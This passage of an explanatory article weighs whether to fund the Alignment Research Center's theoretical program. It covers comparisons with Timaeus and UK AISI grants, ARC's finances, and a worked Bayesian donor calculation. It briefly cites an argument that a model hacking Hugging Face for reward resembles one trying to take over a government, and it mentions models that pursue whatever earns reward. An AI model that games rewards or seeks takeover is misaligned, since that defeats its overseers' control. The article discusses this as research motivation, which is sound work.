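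For comparison, Open Philanthropy says it is interested in Timaeus because the group's mathematical theory of learning could show how data and network design affect a model's behavior in new situations. It says this "could lead to valuable applications" in alignment. Like the reasons for the ARC grants, this is a hope without an estimate of the chance of success.

ARC's finances may be a poor guide to donors' confidence. Grantable's *Alignment Research Center*, a summary of tax filings, shows that ARC's assets fell by about half in 2024, to $3.7 million. But Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* reports that ARC gave about $4.55 million, more than the whole drop, to METR when METR became a separate organization. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, while Grantable shows one of about the same size in 2024. ARC also had money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Christiano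 wrote that ARC returned it to the bankruptcy estate in November 2023.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has explained more about how it chooses projects. Its Alignment Project started in July 2025 with over £15 million and now has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its other backers include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the first awards to 20 February 2026. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI.

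UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applicants competed in the first round. AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. It invited 101 to submit full proposals, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then helped narrow these to 60. ARC's program would probably do well on innovation and worse on actionability, because developers can't yet use its estimators.

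AISI is open to theory, however. Its research priorities include computational complexity and probabilistic methods, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that AISI deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates. One funded project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, has something in common with ARC's work. It concerns a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution, which could make training results easier to predict. The researchers plan to test the method at "meaningful scale", including tests of a change to how transformers work. ARC expects to spend much longer on small networks before it attempts anything similar.

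### How to judge a long shot

A proof is the most secure kind of result, and other mathematicians can check it. ARC has proved theorems about wide random MLPs, but it has released many of its other results only as posts or working notes. Peer reviewers could tell whether those results are correct and new. They would have more trouble judging whether a method for random networks will ever lead to one for trained networks, a question that matters much more to funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $170,000 in 2026 for *The Alignment Journal*, so some donors evidently value more formal publication.

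ARC prefers to judge itself against a baseline, and it chose sampling. According to Neyman, one advantage of this choice is that anyone can check the result by experiment or proof. This has made ARC's failures easier to see, as when its method lost on deep networks in the open contest. But a group can keep beating a baseline on problems that suit its methods without getting closer to solving its original problem.

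Usefulness on current models is harder to fake, but judging research by it favors work that gets results quickly, while ARC is preparing for a time when current methods may stop working. Waiting until then might not make the research easier. Christiano argues that a model that tries to hack Hugging Face to get a reward need not differ in any conceptually interesting way from one that tries to take over a government. If he is right, researchers already know enough about the problem to work on it.

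Another approach is to judge a long shot by how much it would achieve if it worked. Christiano expects many existing approaches to succeed or fail together, because they depend on developers being able to change how a model generalizes by adjusting its training. ARC's methods are supposed to work even if training reliably produces models that do whatever earns a reward. A backup that works when the others fail is worth more than its odds alone suggest. But people can claim a huge benefit for almost any speculative project, so this standard needs a credible estimate of the odds. One commenter points out that success could also have a downside, because compact explanations of how AI systems think could help developers build more capable ones.

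Finally, a funder has to consider what the same people would do otherwise. ARC's researchers could probably find work on monitoring, evaluations or training methods for current models. Whether a 10% chance of a major breakthrough justifies their time depends on how much that other work would achieve.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose two donors, Ana and Ben, are deciding whether to fund ARC or to pay the same researchers to improve existing methods. They estimate ARC's value as

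chance of success × chance that ARC's current work makes the difference × reduction in takeover risk.

They agree that if the program succeeds, ARC's current work has a 40% chance of having made the difference, and that success would cut the risk by 10 percentage points. They also agree that the other work would cut it by 0.1 points. All these numbers are hypothetical, but if the program has a 10% chance of success, multiplying 10% by 40% by 10 points gives a reduction of 0.4 points, the same as Christiano's estimate.

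Ana and Ben disagree only about how often ambitious theoretical programs succeed. Before looking at ARC's results, Ana would have given its program a 5% chance of success and Ben 0.5%. Both judge that the program's record so far is twice as likely if it will eventually succeed as if it will fail. By Bayes' rule, they should each double their odds of success, so Ana's go from 1:19 to 2:19 and Ben's from 1:199 to 2:199.

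| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success before seeing the record | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance after seeing it | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Reduction in risk from funding ARC | 0.38 points | 0.04 points |
| Reduction in risk from the other work | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| Decision | Fund ARC | Fund the other work |

Under these assumptions, ARC is the better choice if its chance of success is above 2.5%. Ana and Ben have seen the same evidence and drawn the same lesson from it, but one of them puts ARC's chance above 2.5% and the other puts it below.

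Either Ana or Ben could reverse their funding decision without changing their estimate of ARC's chance of success. Ben would fund ARC, even with a 1% chance, if he decided that existing methods were nearly hopeless and that the other work would cut the risk by only 0.03 points. Ana would reject ARC, even with a 9.5% chance, if she thought the other work would cut the risk by 0.5 points.

The program would also be a better bet if researchers could tell early that it had failed. Suppose ARC plans four years of work, but in half of the cases where the program fails, the researchers can tell after one year and switch to the other work. Ben would then expect the program to use about 2.5 years of their time instead of four. Funding it would mean giving up only about 0.063 points of risk reduction, and the required chance of success would fall from 2.5% to about 1.6%. Ben would still choose the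 other work, though by a smaller margin.

New results could change either donor's mind. Suppose ARC found an algorithm that explained the 432-parameter network and several others like it, and both donors thought this was ten times as likely in a program that will eventually succeed as in one that will fail. Ben's estimate would rise from 1% to about 9%, and he would fund ARC. Now suppose ARC made no progress on trained networks by the summer of 2027, and both donors thought this was ten times as likely in a program that will eventually fail as in one that will succeed. Ana's estimate would fall to about 1%, and she would stop funding ARC. A win for cumulant propagation in the second round of the contest should change their estimates much less, because ARC's theory already predicts it.
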